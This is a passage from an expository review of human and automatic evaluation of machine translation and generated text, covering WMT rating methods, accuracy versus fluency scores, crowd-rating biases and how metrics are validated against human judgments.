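| 25–40 | Partial and confusing | Often unnatural | Major rewrite |
| 0–20 | Violated, or largely missing or incoherent | – | New translation |

The descriptions are more detailed than ESA's, but like DA+SQM's, they combine qualities that can diverge. They also include editing effort, which can conflict with the other qualities, since an editor could fix "The pharmacy opens at six today" by changing one word.

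The researchers first tested the new scale and instructions alone, with one translation per screen. Professional translators rated English–Japanese translations by three systems and one human. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 13.4 points, compared with 15.9 for ordinary ESA. The time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds. The stability of rankings based on only part of the ratings was practically the same, at .964 for ESA and .962 for the new version, although the paper reports that it improved.

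A larger test used ten translations of each text, including a human one, and varied how many appeared together:

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two raters | Average difference when a rater repeats a score | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
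| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen. This cuts the time needed by 31%, presumably because the rater has to read and understand the source less often.

The evidence that the ratings improved is weaker. Raters were no more consistent with themselves with three translations. They disagreed with each other 15% less, but the gap between the best and worst systems' average scores also shrank, by 17%, from 22.4 to 18.7 points. When raters use less of the scale, their scores differ less even if their judgments are no more alike.

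Raters marked fewer errors and gave higher scores when they saw several translations. This contradicted another of the researchers' expectations, that finding a mistake in one translation would help raters find mistakes in the others. The raters may have stopped marking trivial errors once they could see worse ones, or they may have read each translation less closely.

The experiment also tested Graham and colleagues' worry about rating a translation beside excellent ones. Each translation appeared on more than one screen, so the researchers could compare its scores beside stronger and weaker competitors. Stronger competitors lowered its score by 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the number of translations and how the researchers measured the competition. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference to its score.

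The effect is therefore real but small, and random grouping spreads it fairly evenly across systems. It could still matter when scores are close. With three translations per screen, the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart.

The human translation ranked fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three together. But at WMT 2025, other raters had used ordinary ESA on a larger set of the same English–Japanese texts and ranked the human translation first. The choice of raters may have affected its rank more than the number of translations shown at once.

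### What changed in 2026

WMT adopted contrastive ratings in 2026. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on reference translations for evaluation, cites the organisers' findings, which are subtitled *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. "Dynamic" refers to WMT's plan to collect some human ratings for nearly all systems but show raters the weaker ones less and less often as results came in. In 2025, the organisers used automatic metrics to decide which systems people would rate.

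This puts more of the raters' time into comparing closely matched systems, where WMT needs it most. But the groups of translations are no longer entirely random. As weak systems drop out, the remaining ones are rated alongside stronger systems, which lowered scores slightly in the English–Japanese experiment. Scores from early and late in the evaluation may therefore not be quite comparable.

A single score may now reflect how well a system follows instructions, as well as the meaning and fluency of its translation. Under the rules WMT published for 2026, systems receive instructions with each text, such as to use a formal style, follow a glossary or preserve the formatting of a web page. Failing to follow them counts as a translation error.

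WMT chose Pearmut, a tool by Zouhar and Kocmi, to collect the ratings. To set up a contrastive evaluation, a user writes a short file containing the texts and types three commands. The tool includes tutorials for 18 language pairs. The rating itself still takes the most time. WMT's English–Japanese evaluation in 2025 had 7,182 ratings at about 89 seconds each, or 178 hours of work. Even if the contrastive display saved 31% of that, about 123 hours would remain.

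### Accuracy and fluency get separate scores again

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, argue that a single score hides important differences between very good translations. Most of them work at Yandex, and one of the systems they evaluated was Yandex's own. In their method, RATE, raters mark each error, assign it to one of ten categories (or "other") and grade its severity from 1 to 5. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 for accuracy (adequacy) and separately for fluency.

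The researchers applied RATE to 497 English–Russian segments from WMT 2024, each with a human translation and translations by the seven top-rated systems. Thirteen professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview rated the translations. They saw all eight translations of a segment together and worked without time pressure.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
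| Human | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude-3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 76.1 | 81.1 | 78.6 |
| Yandex | 73.9 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
| ONLINE-G | 71.5 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 71.4 | 69.0 | 70.2 |

The human translation and Dubformer's are level on average score, but Dubformer's scored higher for accuracy and the human one for fluency, so the choice between them depends on the purpose. The same is true of Claude-3.5 and Yandex. Claude-3.5 scored 8.5 points higher for accuracy, which would matter in safety instructions, while Yandex scored 4 points higher for fluency, which might matter more in an advertisement.

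The accuracy and fluency rankings have a correlation of .60 (calculated from the table), compared with an average of .89 in WMT's 2007 evaluation. Part of the drop comes from leaving out the weak systems, whose inclusion raises such correlations. But evaluators now often have to choose between strong systems, and for that choice a fluency score adds information that an accuracy score doesn't.

Even translations that read well overall had many language flaws. Per segment, the experts marked an average of 3.0 errors of form, such as awkward phrasing or bad grammar, and 1.6 errors of meaning. The errors of meaning were more serious, with an average severity of 3.9 compared with 2.7 for errors of form.

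Raters seem to have distinguished accuracy from fluency even though they scored both at the same time. The number of meaning errors in a segment correlated at −.65 with its accuracy score and −.27 with its fluency score. For errors of form, the correlations were −.21 with accuracy and −.61 with fluency. Because the same person marked the errors and gave the scores, these correlations show that each rater was consistent but don't show whether another rater would have agreed.

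The paper does not report how closely the RATE experts agreed, because only one of them rated each segment. That expert scored all eight translations of the segment, which evens out differences in strictness between experts but not a shared preference for certain phrasing. The finding that machines surpassed the human translation on accuracy is also based on only one human translation in one language pair.

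### Better raters or a better method?

Popov and colleagues also had another group rate the same translations with ESA. These raters were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a degree or experience in translation. The table compares both groups with WMT's ESA raters on the same texts:

| | WMT's ESA | New ESA | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
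| Clusters among the eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Most of the change came from repeating ESA with new raters rather than from switching to RATE. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter more than the method. Unlike the original raters, however, the new raters saw all eight translations together and had extra examples of major and minor errors in Russian, so the display and the instructions may have helped too.

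RATE's raters also found 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters found 21% of those marked by RATE's raters. The 90% overstates the match, because a segment in which WMT's raters marked nothing counts as a perfect match. For example, if WMT's raters had marked nothing in 60% of the segments, the match in the others would be 75%. People who mark seven times as many errors will also match more of someone else's by chance. The new ESA raters repeated the work so that each segment had three ratings, and the marks of two people overlapped by 59%.

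It is unclear whether a single score favours fluency or accuracy. Kocmi and colleagues say that direct assessment favours fluency, while Popov and colleagues say that ESA favours accuracy. In the new ESA ratings, the order of the eight translations correlated at .90 with RATE's accuracy order and .79 with its fluency order. That fits Popov and colleagues' view, but with only eight translations the difference could easily be due to chance. Other raters with other instructions might also weigh accuracy and fluency differently.

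Separate scores from experts take a long time to collect. The typical RATE rating took 6.3 minutes, compared with 2.5 minutes for the new ESA group. Popov and colleagues give 34 seconds for WMT's raters, which appears to come from the earlier English–German test; WMT reported 23 seconds for English–Russian. At 6.3 minutes each, the 3,976 RATE ratings would take about 418 hours, compared with 25 hours at 23 seconds each. The study didn't test how much of that time went to the second score rather than to the error categories, the comments and the more careful reading.

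## 2010 to 2026: the same choices for summaries, dialogue and chatbot answers

In 2025 WMT also tested language models on tasks other than translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how people rated the models' summaries of product and restaurant reviews and their answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a news article about a new shopping complex. Raters gave each text several scores from 1 to 7 instead of one overall score. They scored answers for instruction following, naturalness and coherence, and summaries for faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence.

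Sixteen models answered the same 46 questions in each of ten languages. These are some of their average scores:

| Model | Instruction following | Naturalness | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 6.24 | 5.94 | 6.20 | 6.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.25 | 5.80 | 6.22 | 6.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.17 | 5.65 | 6.09 | 5.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.02 | 5.73 | 5.93 | 5.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.10 | 5.57 | 5.95 | 5.87 |
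| Mistral 7B | 4.49 | 3.88 | 4.43 | 4.27 |

Llama 4 Maverick ranked fourth for naturalness but tenth for instruction following. Across all 16 models, the two rankings correlate at .84, but among the ten best they correlate at only .32 (calculated from the published averages). Popov and colleagues' accuracy and fluency scores for strong translation systems diverged in a similar way. Some of the divergence is probably due to chance, because the ten models are so close together.

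Nobody asked the raters for an overall judgment, so the results can't show how they would have weighed the criteria. The organisers averaged the scores, which gives naturalness a third of the weight for answers and a quarter for summaries. The criteria also overlap, since an answer in the wrong language gets a 1 for both instruction following and naturalness.

None of the three questions about open answers is about whether the answer is true. An answer that follows the instructions, reads well and is well organised could get a 7 on every scale even if it contains a false date.

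### What replaces adequacy

A translation should express everything in its source and add nothing, so a rater can compare the two. Other kinds of generated text don't have such a simple relationship with their input:

| Text | What the rater can compare it with | Questions that replace adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Text generated from data, such as a weather forecast | The data | Are all the facts there? Did the system add any? |
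| Summary | A longer text, most of which it should leave out | Does the original support every statement? Are the key points there? |
| Reply in a conversation | The conversation so far | Is it relevant? Does it make sense? |
| Answer to an open question | The request and the facts | Does it do what the user asked? Is it true? |

Suppose nine reviews of a pharmacy complain about the queues and one praises the car park. The summary "The car park is good" is completely faithful but misses the main point. WMT's raters could give it a 7 for faithfulness and a low score for coverage, but they first had to decide which points were important, and careful people may disagree about that.

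Raters can still misjudge a summary when they have the source texts to compare it with. WMT's raters knew English and the language of the summary, but the reviews could be in several other languages, so the organisers supplied machine translations into English. A translation error could make a faithful summary look wrong, much as a faulty reference can mislead someone who rates translations.

*Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) groups accuracy, adequacy, relevance and correctness as one kind of criterion. But even for short texts generated from data, a single score for content can hide whether a text leaves out information or adds it. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) had crowd workers tick one box if a text left out information and another if it added some. In these judgements of three systems, TGen left out the least and Slug2Slug added the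 least.

### 204 names for 71 criteria

Researchers have invented many names for the qualities they ask people to rate. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers with human evaluations from the main conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single criterion, and used 204 names for the criteria. After grouping criteria that seemed to measure the same thing, Howcroft and colleagues counted 71 distinct ones.

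For 279 of the 478 evaluations (58%), the paper didn't define the criterion. For 311 (65%), it didn't give the question that raters answered, and for 98 it didn't name the criterion.

The figure of 71 is rough. When nine of the researchers separately assigned criteria from ten other papers to the groups, their agreement was .12 on a scale where 0 is chance. The five who agreed best with the others reached .25. The researchers revised their guidelines again before the final count, but if specialists can't tell from a paper what its raters judged, they will have trouble comparing its results with those of other papers.

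Even a familiar name can be misleading. Novikova and colleagues equate fluency with naturalness and ask whether a native speaker could have produced the text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, use "fluency" for a question about whether an answer contains bad grammar or spelling mistakes. These two invented sentences would get opposite results:

| Sentence | Could a native speaker have produced it? | Free of grammar and spelling mistakes? |
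|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy effects its closure at six today. | Probably not | Yes |
| The pharmacy shuts at six today so dont be late. | Yes | No |

A system that writes like the first sentence would look fluent in one study and disfluent in the other. Shimorina and Belz based part of their datasheet for recording evaluations on work by Howcroft and colleagues.

### Scores or preferences

WMT's 2007 comparison of scoring and ranking changed several things at once. *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) kept more of them constant. The paper reports three pairs of experiments, and both experiments in a pair used the same systems and the same questions about clarity and fluency. In one experiment, raters scored each text by itself. In the other, they saw two texts side by side and moved a slider towards the better one, further if their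 preference was stronger.

Clarity was the closest equivalent of adequacy. For descriptions of pictures, for example, it meant how easily someone could find the right picture among several. The table shows agreement between raters as Kendall's W, which is 1 if all raters rank the systems identically and 0 if their rankings have nothing in common:

| Texts | Clarity: scores | Clarity: preferences | Fluency: scores | Fluency: preferences |
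|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people in Wikipedia articles | .54 | .72 | .76 | .73 |
| Weather forecasts | .50 | .63 | .53 | .54 |
| Descriptions of pictures | .47 | .57 | .68 | .65 |

Asking raters for preferences improved their agreement about clarity every time but made almost no difference for fluency. Perhaps raters have a firm idea of what good English is but need a second text to judge how clear the first is.

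Comparing texts also removes differences in strictness between raters, because a lenient rater is lenient towards both texts. When raters scored the clarity of picture descriptions on a slider without numbers, the scores depended more on who the rater was than on which system had written the text. When raters gave a preference between two descriptions instead, the rater had no significant effect on the clarity results.

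Belz and Kow also found more significant differences between systems when they collected preferences instead of scores, but partly because they collected more judgments that way. For the picture descriptions, they had 3,136 preferences and only 896 scored texts. The Wikipedia experiment is a fairer test because it had 300 of each. Of its 45 pairs of systems, 26 differed significantly on clarity using preferences and 19 using scores. On fluency, 24 pairs differed using preferences and 27 using scores.

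A year later, Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, tested the scale itself by comparing seven labelled categories with an unmarked slider. They reused some of the earlier ratings, so the two studies are not fully independent. Raters strongly preferred the slider, but it didn't make them clearly more consistent:

| Agreement (Kendall's W) | Seven categories | Slider |
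|---|---|---|
| Pictures, adequacy | .60 | .47, then .60 when repeated |
| Pictures, fluency | .64 | .68, then .73 when repeated |
| Forecasts, clarity | .50, then .45 when repeated | .49 |
| Forecasts, readability | .53, then .49 when repeated | .48 |

The systems' average scores on the two scales correlated at about .95 in the main experiments. This fits Graham and colleagues' later finding that a slider did not improve agreement until they had filtered the workers and standardised their scores.

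The picture descriptions also allowed a rare test of whether the ratings were valid. In a separate experiment, people had to pick out the right picture using only its description. Across the eight sources of descriptions (six systems and two groups of people), average adequacy scores correlated at between .87 and .93 with how often readers succeeded, whichever scale the raters used. For fluency, the correlations were only .3 to .5. Eight sources are few, but whether raters judged adequacy or fluency seems to have mattered much more than which scale they used.

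### Asking one question at a time

Novikova and colleagues varied both the way of scoring and the number of questions in a task. They took 100 texts from each of three data-to-text systems, and three crowd workers rated each text for informativeness (adequacy), naturalness (fluency) and overall quality. They used three methods:

- A six-point scale.
- Magnitude estimation. The worker sees a reference sentence with a fixed score, such as 100, and gives 200 to a text that seems twice as good or 50 to one that seems half as good.
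- RankME. The worker also uses magnitude estimation, but scores the different systems' texts relative to each other.

In one set-up, workers answered all three questions about a text together, with the data on the screen. In the other, each question was a separate task, and workers who rated naturalness didn't see the data. The table shows agreement as an intra-class correlation, where 1 means complete agreement:

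| Question | Method | Asked together | Asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Six-point scale | .93 | .78 |
| | Magnitude estimation | .59 | .79 |
| | RankME | .72 | .82 |
| Naturalness | Six-point scale | .07 | .12 |
| | Magnitude estimation | −.03 | .27 |
| | RankME | .11 | .42 |
| Overall quality | Six-point scale | .02 | .41 |
| | Magnitude estimation | .22 | .60 |
| | RankME | .10 | .68 |

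Separating the questions improved agreement in eight of the nine comparisons. RankME improved agreement only when workers answered the questions separately. Its agreement then averaged .64 over the three questions, compared with .44 for the six-point scale. When workers answered all three questions on one screen, RankME averaged .31 and the six-point scale .34.

The set-up also changed what "overall quality" measured, even though the question, texts and six-point scale stayed the same. When workers gave all the scores together, their quality scores followed the language, correlating at .54 with naturalness and .00 with informativeness. When they gave the scores separately, quality followed the content, and the correlations were −.01 with naturalness and .54 with informativeness.

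Novikova and colleagues suggest that quality and informativeness correlate in the separate tasks because workers could see the data in both. The texts may also have differed too little in naturalness for it to affect overall quality. None of the methods clearly ranked all three systems by naturalness. In Graham and colleagues' translation experiments, adequacy and fluency still correlated strongly when workers rated them separately, but those correlations were calculated from the average scores of systems that differed much more.

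The organisers of a competition for data-to-text systems used RankME to evaluate 20 entries and a baseline, according to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019). Workers compared five texts at a time. In separate tasks, they judged quality with the data on the screen and naturalness without it.

### Ratings that shift and ratings that repeat

Crowd workers seem to suit some questions better than others. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites research from 2020 that recommends experts for judging whether a text is useful or repeats itself. It also cites a 2021 study by Karpinska and colleagues, who needed English teachers to tell human writing from machine-generated text. In that study, crowd workers' scores for stories also changed depending on what else the workers saw.

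A year later, Ji and colleagues adapted direct assessment to live conversations with chatbots and reported almost the same results when they repeated the evaluation. Both this finding and the earlier one can be true, although they seem to contradict each other.

Suppose workers score a machine-written story 20 points lower when they can compare it with human stories. Two evaluations that include human stories will produce the same low score, and a third without them will produce a score 20 points higher. The first two are a successful replication, but their agreement doesn't show that the low score is right. A replication can't detect the effect of showing human stories if both evaluations show them.

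Averaging also makes results repeatable even when individual ratings are poor. If two workers' scores for the same chatbot correlate at only .2, the averages of two groups of 100 workers will correlate at about .96, provided their errors are independent. A bias that all the workers share doesn't average out. Evaluators can therefore rely on a good replication when comparing chatbots under the same conditions, but not when comparing scores from studies with different displays.

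### One score for a chatbot's answer

Developers also use people's ratings to train language models, so a bias in the ratings can change how the models write. Developers usually collect either a score for each answer or a choice between two answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared the two methods and found that they could lead to contradictory preferences in 60% of the data. Ties probably explain part of this. People treated two answers as equal in 41% of cases when they scored them separately, but in only 31% when they compared them directly.

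Hosking and colleagues studied what influences a single score. They collected 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and step-by-step instructions. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote some. One group of crowd workers rated them from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. Another group answered yes or no to questions about ten kinds of error.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's input lowered it much less. The researchers found no effect from four kinds of error, including bad grammar, but these errors were so rare that the study could hardly have detected an effect.

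People may care about the truth but not have noticed the factual errors. The workers who looked for them specifically also agreed less about factual errors (.64) than about refusals (.94), and mistakes in identifying an error make its effect look smaller in a regression. Either way, an answer can get a high overall score despite being wrong.

Workers who checked for errors also gave an overall score afterwards, and their scores followed the errors more closely than those of the other group. This even changed which model came first:

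| Model | Overall score without an error check | Overall score after an error check |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |

Falcon's answers were irrelevant or misrepresented the input more than twice as often as MPT's, and workers seem to have penalised these errors more after checking for them. The differences are small, but they suggest that an error check can change a later overall score. The tests of Error Span Annotation for translation had not isolated this effect.

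Separate questions don't guarantee separate judgments, however. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. Workers marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Neither of those depends on what the user asked, so the workers seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then found fault with everything.

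### Confident answers hide their errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers again checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out those in which the model refused to respond:

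| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers considered the authoritative answers the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers' sample had only 300 answers, about 60 of each kind if they split them evenly among the five versions they tested, so their figures could easily be off by several percentage points. They also knew what they were looking for. But neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

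Complicated language had less influence. Workers marked 5.1% of answers in simple language and 4.4% of those in technical language as factually wrong. The researchers' figures were 25.0% and 18.6%.

Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation .68). This may be because better answers sound more confident, but training on such scores could teach a model to sound confident whether or not it is right. Llama 2, whose training relied heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models also differed in other ways.

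The workers were told to look up facts in Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on both. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, check each answer for seven kinds of error and give it an overall score.

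## What the ratings can validate

Developers can't ask people to rate every version of a system, so they use automatic metrics for most comparisons and human ratings to decide which metrics to trust. If the ratings don't measure some aspect of quality, such as whether the meaning is right, developers can still end up trusting a metric that doesn't measure it either, because its scores match the ratings.

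To validate a metric, researchers run it on translations that people have already rated. They can then compare the scores at two levels:

- System level. They average each system's metric scores and its ratings, and check whether the two averages put the systems in the same order.
- Segment level. They take two translations of the same sentence and check whether the metric gives the higher score to the one that people rated higher.

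### One metric, two verdicts

Suppose a metric reads only the English translation and estimates how natural it sounds. These are invented average scores for five systems:

| System | Adequacy | Fluency | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 65 | 61 |
| B | 75 | 68 | 66 |
| C | 45 | 75 | 78 |
| D | 60 | 72 | 80 |
| E | 30 | 55 | 40 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

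Here d is the difference between a system's two ranks, and n is the number of systems. The metric ranks the systems in the same order as the fluency ratings except that it swaps C and D, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. For adequacy, Σd² is 18 and ρ is 0.1. The metric orders nine of the ten pairs of systems correctly by fluency but only five by adequacy, which is no better than chance.

At segment level, the metric would score "The pharmacy opens at six today" above "The pharmacy shuts itself today at the six o'clock". This ranking is correct if people rated fluency and wrong if they rated adequacy.

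When the two ratings are averaged, adequacy has more influence on the ranking because its scores range over 55 points and fluency scores over only 20. The averages rank the systems A, B, D, C, E, the same order as adequacy alone, so the metric would fail this test too.

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found a similar imbalance in real data. They calculated separate adequacy and fluency scores from the errors that experts had marked with MQM at WMT in 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, depending on the language pair and year, the system with better adequacy had worse fluency. A metric that gives one score can agree with only one of the two rankings of each such pair. The full MQM score agreed with adequacy on 96% of pairs and with fluency on 76%, so WMT's tests favoured metrics that lean towards adequacy.

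This is partly because MQM takes off more points for errors of meaning, and partly because of the choice of systems. When Shayegh and colleagues constructed artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, the full MQM score agreed with fluency on 82% of pairs and with adequacy on only 62%. The same metric could therefore pass or fail depending on which systems entered the competition. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) proposes weighting the real systems so that evaluators can choose the balance between adequacy and fluency.

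### People and metrics disagree about SYSTRAN

In 2007, Callison-Burch and colleagues tested 11 metrics against their four kinds of human judgment. SYSTRAN's entries came first 32% of the time when people judged the translations, but only 2% of the time when metrics did. The figures for the University of Edinburgh's entries were 20% and 41%.

The metrics compared each translation with a single reference, so a system could lose points for using different words. Koehn and Monz had already suggested in 2006 that BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, underrated systems based on linguistic rules. SYSTRAN's entry used such rules and then corrected the output statistically.

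The best metric also depended on the language and the question. The table shows average correlations with people's system rankings:

| | Adequacy | Fluency | Sentence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English** | | | |
| Semantic role overlap | .774 | .839 | .803 |
| BLEU | .690 | .722 | .672 |
| **Out of English** | | | |
| BLEU | .657 | .445 | .352 |
| Metric tuned to fluency | .534 | .419 | .368 |
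| Metric tuned to adequacy | .498 | .414 | .385 |

For translation into English, semantic role overlap matched human judgments of adequacy, fluency and sentence ranking better than any other metric. It checks whether the same words play the same parts in the translation and the reference. For translation out of English, BLEU came first of six metrics on adequacy and fluency but fifth on sentence ranking.

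Two metrics were tuned on the previous year's ratings, one to match fluency and the other to match adequacy, but neither was the best match for the kind of rating it was tuned on. The fluency-tuned metric matched adequacy better than the adequacy-tuned one did. With so few systems and no significance tests, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Tuning one metric to three kinds of judgment

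Denkowski and Lavie tested tuning more thoroughly. Their metric, METEOR-NEXT, matches words in a translation with words in a reference, including synonyms and paraphrases:

F = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

score = F × (1 − γ(c/m)^β)

P is the share of the translation's words that have a match, and R is the share of the reference's words that do. Synonyms count for less than exact matches. The second formula lowers the score when the m matched words form many separate runs, c, instead of following the reference's order. Tuning means searching for the values of α, β, γ and the match weights that best reproduce a set of human judgments.

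They tuned the metric to adequacy ratings, rankings and editing effort, which is the number of changes needed to correct a translation. Here are the results of tuning on earlier data and testing on later data. The ranking column shows the share of people's pairwise choices that the metric reproduced, and the other two show correlations without their sign.

| Tuned to | Adequacy | Ranking | Editing effort |
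|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | .625 | .614 | .590 |
| Ranking | .626 | .621 | .573 |
| Editing effort | .623 | .615 | .596 |
| (BLEU, for comparison) | .533 | .510 | .489 |

The kind of judgment made little difference. All three versions were much better than BLEU, and they were almost equally good at predicting adequacy. Denkowski and Lavie recommend editing effort because it gave the most stable settings from one data set to the next. Rankings gave the least stable settings. If one year's translations differed mostly in word endings, for example, the resulting settings could be useless the next year.

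The results are similar partly because tuning can't add information that the formula leaves out. If the reference is "The pharmacy closes at six today" and "shuts" counts as a synonym of "closes", settings tuned to the 2008 adequacy ratings give the notice with "opens" 0.69 and the clumsy notice 0.51. Settings tuned to the 2008 rankings give them 0.67 and 0.65. All six sets of published settings put the factually wrong notice first, because the formula treats "opens" as just one unmatched word.

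### Why averages work for systems but not for sentences

Suppose one person's score for a translation typically differs by 20 points from the average a very large group would give it. If evaluators collect one score for each of 1,000 translations by a system, and the errors are independent, those errors add only about 20/√1000 = 0.6 points of uncertainty to the system's average. But the score for each translation is still typically off by about 20 points.

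Evaluators who want reliable scores for sentences need several ratings of each one. If two people's ratings have a correlation of r, the average of k people's ratings has this reliability:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Even a perfect metric can't correlate with the ratings more closely than the square root of their reliability. With r = 0.3, the results are:

| Ratings per sentence | Reliability | Highest possible correlation for a metric |
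|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .55 |
| 2 | .46 | .68 |
| 5 | .68 | .83 |
| 15 | .87 | .93 |
| 40 | .94 | .97 |

If each sentence had only one rating, a metric with a correlation of .50 would look poor but be close to the highest correlation it could achieve. With 15 ratings per sentence, the same correlation would show that the metric is weak.

For *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) collected between 15 and 80 usable ratings for each translation, citing their own earlier evidence that averages of this many ratings can be replicated. A budget of 3,000 ratings covers 3,000 translations once or 200 translations 15 times. The first is better for comparing systems, because it covers more of their output, and the second is better for testing metrics on single sentences.

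### When the standard changes, so does the winner

Graham and colleagues used these averages to re-examine a 2013 competition for quality estimation programs, which score translations without a reference. The organisers had judged the programs by how well they predicted editing effort. The study repeated the evaluation with direct assessment of adequacy as the standard:

| Program | Rank by editing effort | Rank by direct assessment |
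|---|---|---|
| DCU-SYMC-rc | 1 | 2 |
| SHEFMIN-FS | 2 | 7 |
| DCU-SYMC-ra | 3 | 6 |
| CNGL-SVRPLS | 4 | 3 |
| CMU-ISL-noB | 5 | 1 |
| CNGL-SVR | 6 | 4 |
| CMU-ISL-full | 7 | 5 |

Across all 17 programs, the two rankings still had a correlation of about .91, because both standards put the same seven programs at the top and the same four at the bottom. Within the top seven, the correlation was about −.07 (both calculated from the published ranks). Either standard could therefore be used to identify the good programs, but the two rankings of those programs were unrelated.

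Ratings and editing effort agreed fairly well on individual translations, with a correlation of .678, but both had errors. One person left an ungrammatical Spanish sentence uncorrected, which gave it a perfect score for editing effort. A system translated "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference said "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both could be correct, but raters who compared the translation only with the reference gave it an average of 43%.

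Graham and colleagues recommend direct assessment over measuring editing effort because the latter relies on a program to count the changes. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict how much meaning a translation conveys. A company that wants to predict its editors' workload would still need to test the prediction programs against editing.

### Metrics that match experts better than other raters do

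Freitag and colleagues tested the metrics from WMT 2020 against both WMT's ratings and their own MQM scores from professionals. The order of the metrics changed completely. These are the average correlations (Kendall's tau) for machine translations:

| | With WMT's ratings | With MQM |
|---|---|---|
| English–German systems | .44 | .64 |
| Chinese–English systems | .31 | .44 |
| English–German segments | .17 | .23 |
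| Chinese–English segments | .16 | .30 |

Nearly all the metrics also agreed with MQM more closely than WMT's ratings did. This is evidence against the WMT ratings, not all of which came from crowd workers.

The result can arise from having too few ratings, so it doesn't show that metrics assess translations better than people do. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that average ratings only estimate what an unlimited number of ratings would show. If two systems really differ by one point, and the difference between their average ratings has a standard error of two points, the ratings will put the systems in the right order only 69% of the time. A metric that gets 75% of such pairs right would beat them. With 16 times as many ratings, people would be right 98% of the time, while the metric would stay at 75% because running it again gives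 the same answer.

When Freitag and colleagues included human translations, the metrics' average system-level correlation with MQM fell to .12 for English–German and .16 for Chinese–English. Human translations scored well ahead of machine translations under MQM, but often not under the metrics. A metric that works for comparing machine translations may therefore be useless for testing a claim of human parity.

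Poor ratings can do more damage when metrics learn from them. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe two metrics that learned from ratings. COMET-22 learned from direct assessments that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019, and MetricX-25 learned first from direct assessments and then from a mixture of those and MQM scores. A large training set partly cancels out random errors, but not preferences that raters share. If crowd workers favour literal translations, a metric can learn to favour them too, and it would then score higher when tested against more crowd ratings.

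### The 2025 evaluation of metrics

WMT's 2025 competition judged metrics against that year's ESA and MQM ratings. The second ESA rating of each translation arrived too late for the main results, so most of the segment-level results depend on one person's rating of each translation.

For systems, the organisers used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the ratings and the metric separate two systems. Each pair contributes:

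1 − |p(ratings) − p(metric)|

The two p-values come from significance tests of whether the first system is better than the second. If they are .02 and .30, the pair contributes .72, even though both the ratings and the metric favour the same system. If they are .49 and .51, it contributes .98, because neither the ratings nor the metric shows a real difference.

For segments, the organisers counted how often a metric and a rater ranked two translations the same way, including ties. People often give two translations the same score, but metrics rarely do, so a procedure called tie calibration treats small differences between metric scores as ties. Shayegh and colleagues cite recent evidence that this procedure is unreliable.

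Here are some of the average results for the 14 language pairs with references:

| Evaluator | What it reads | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
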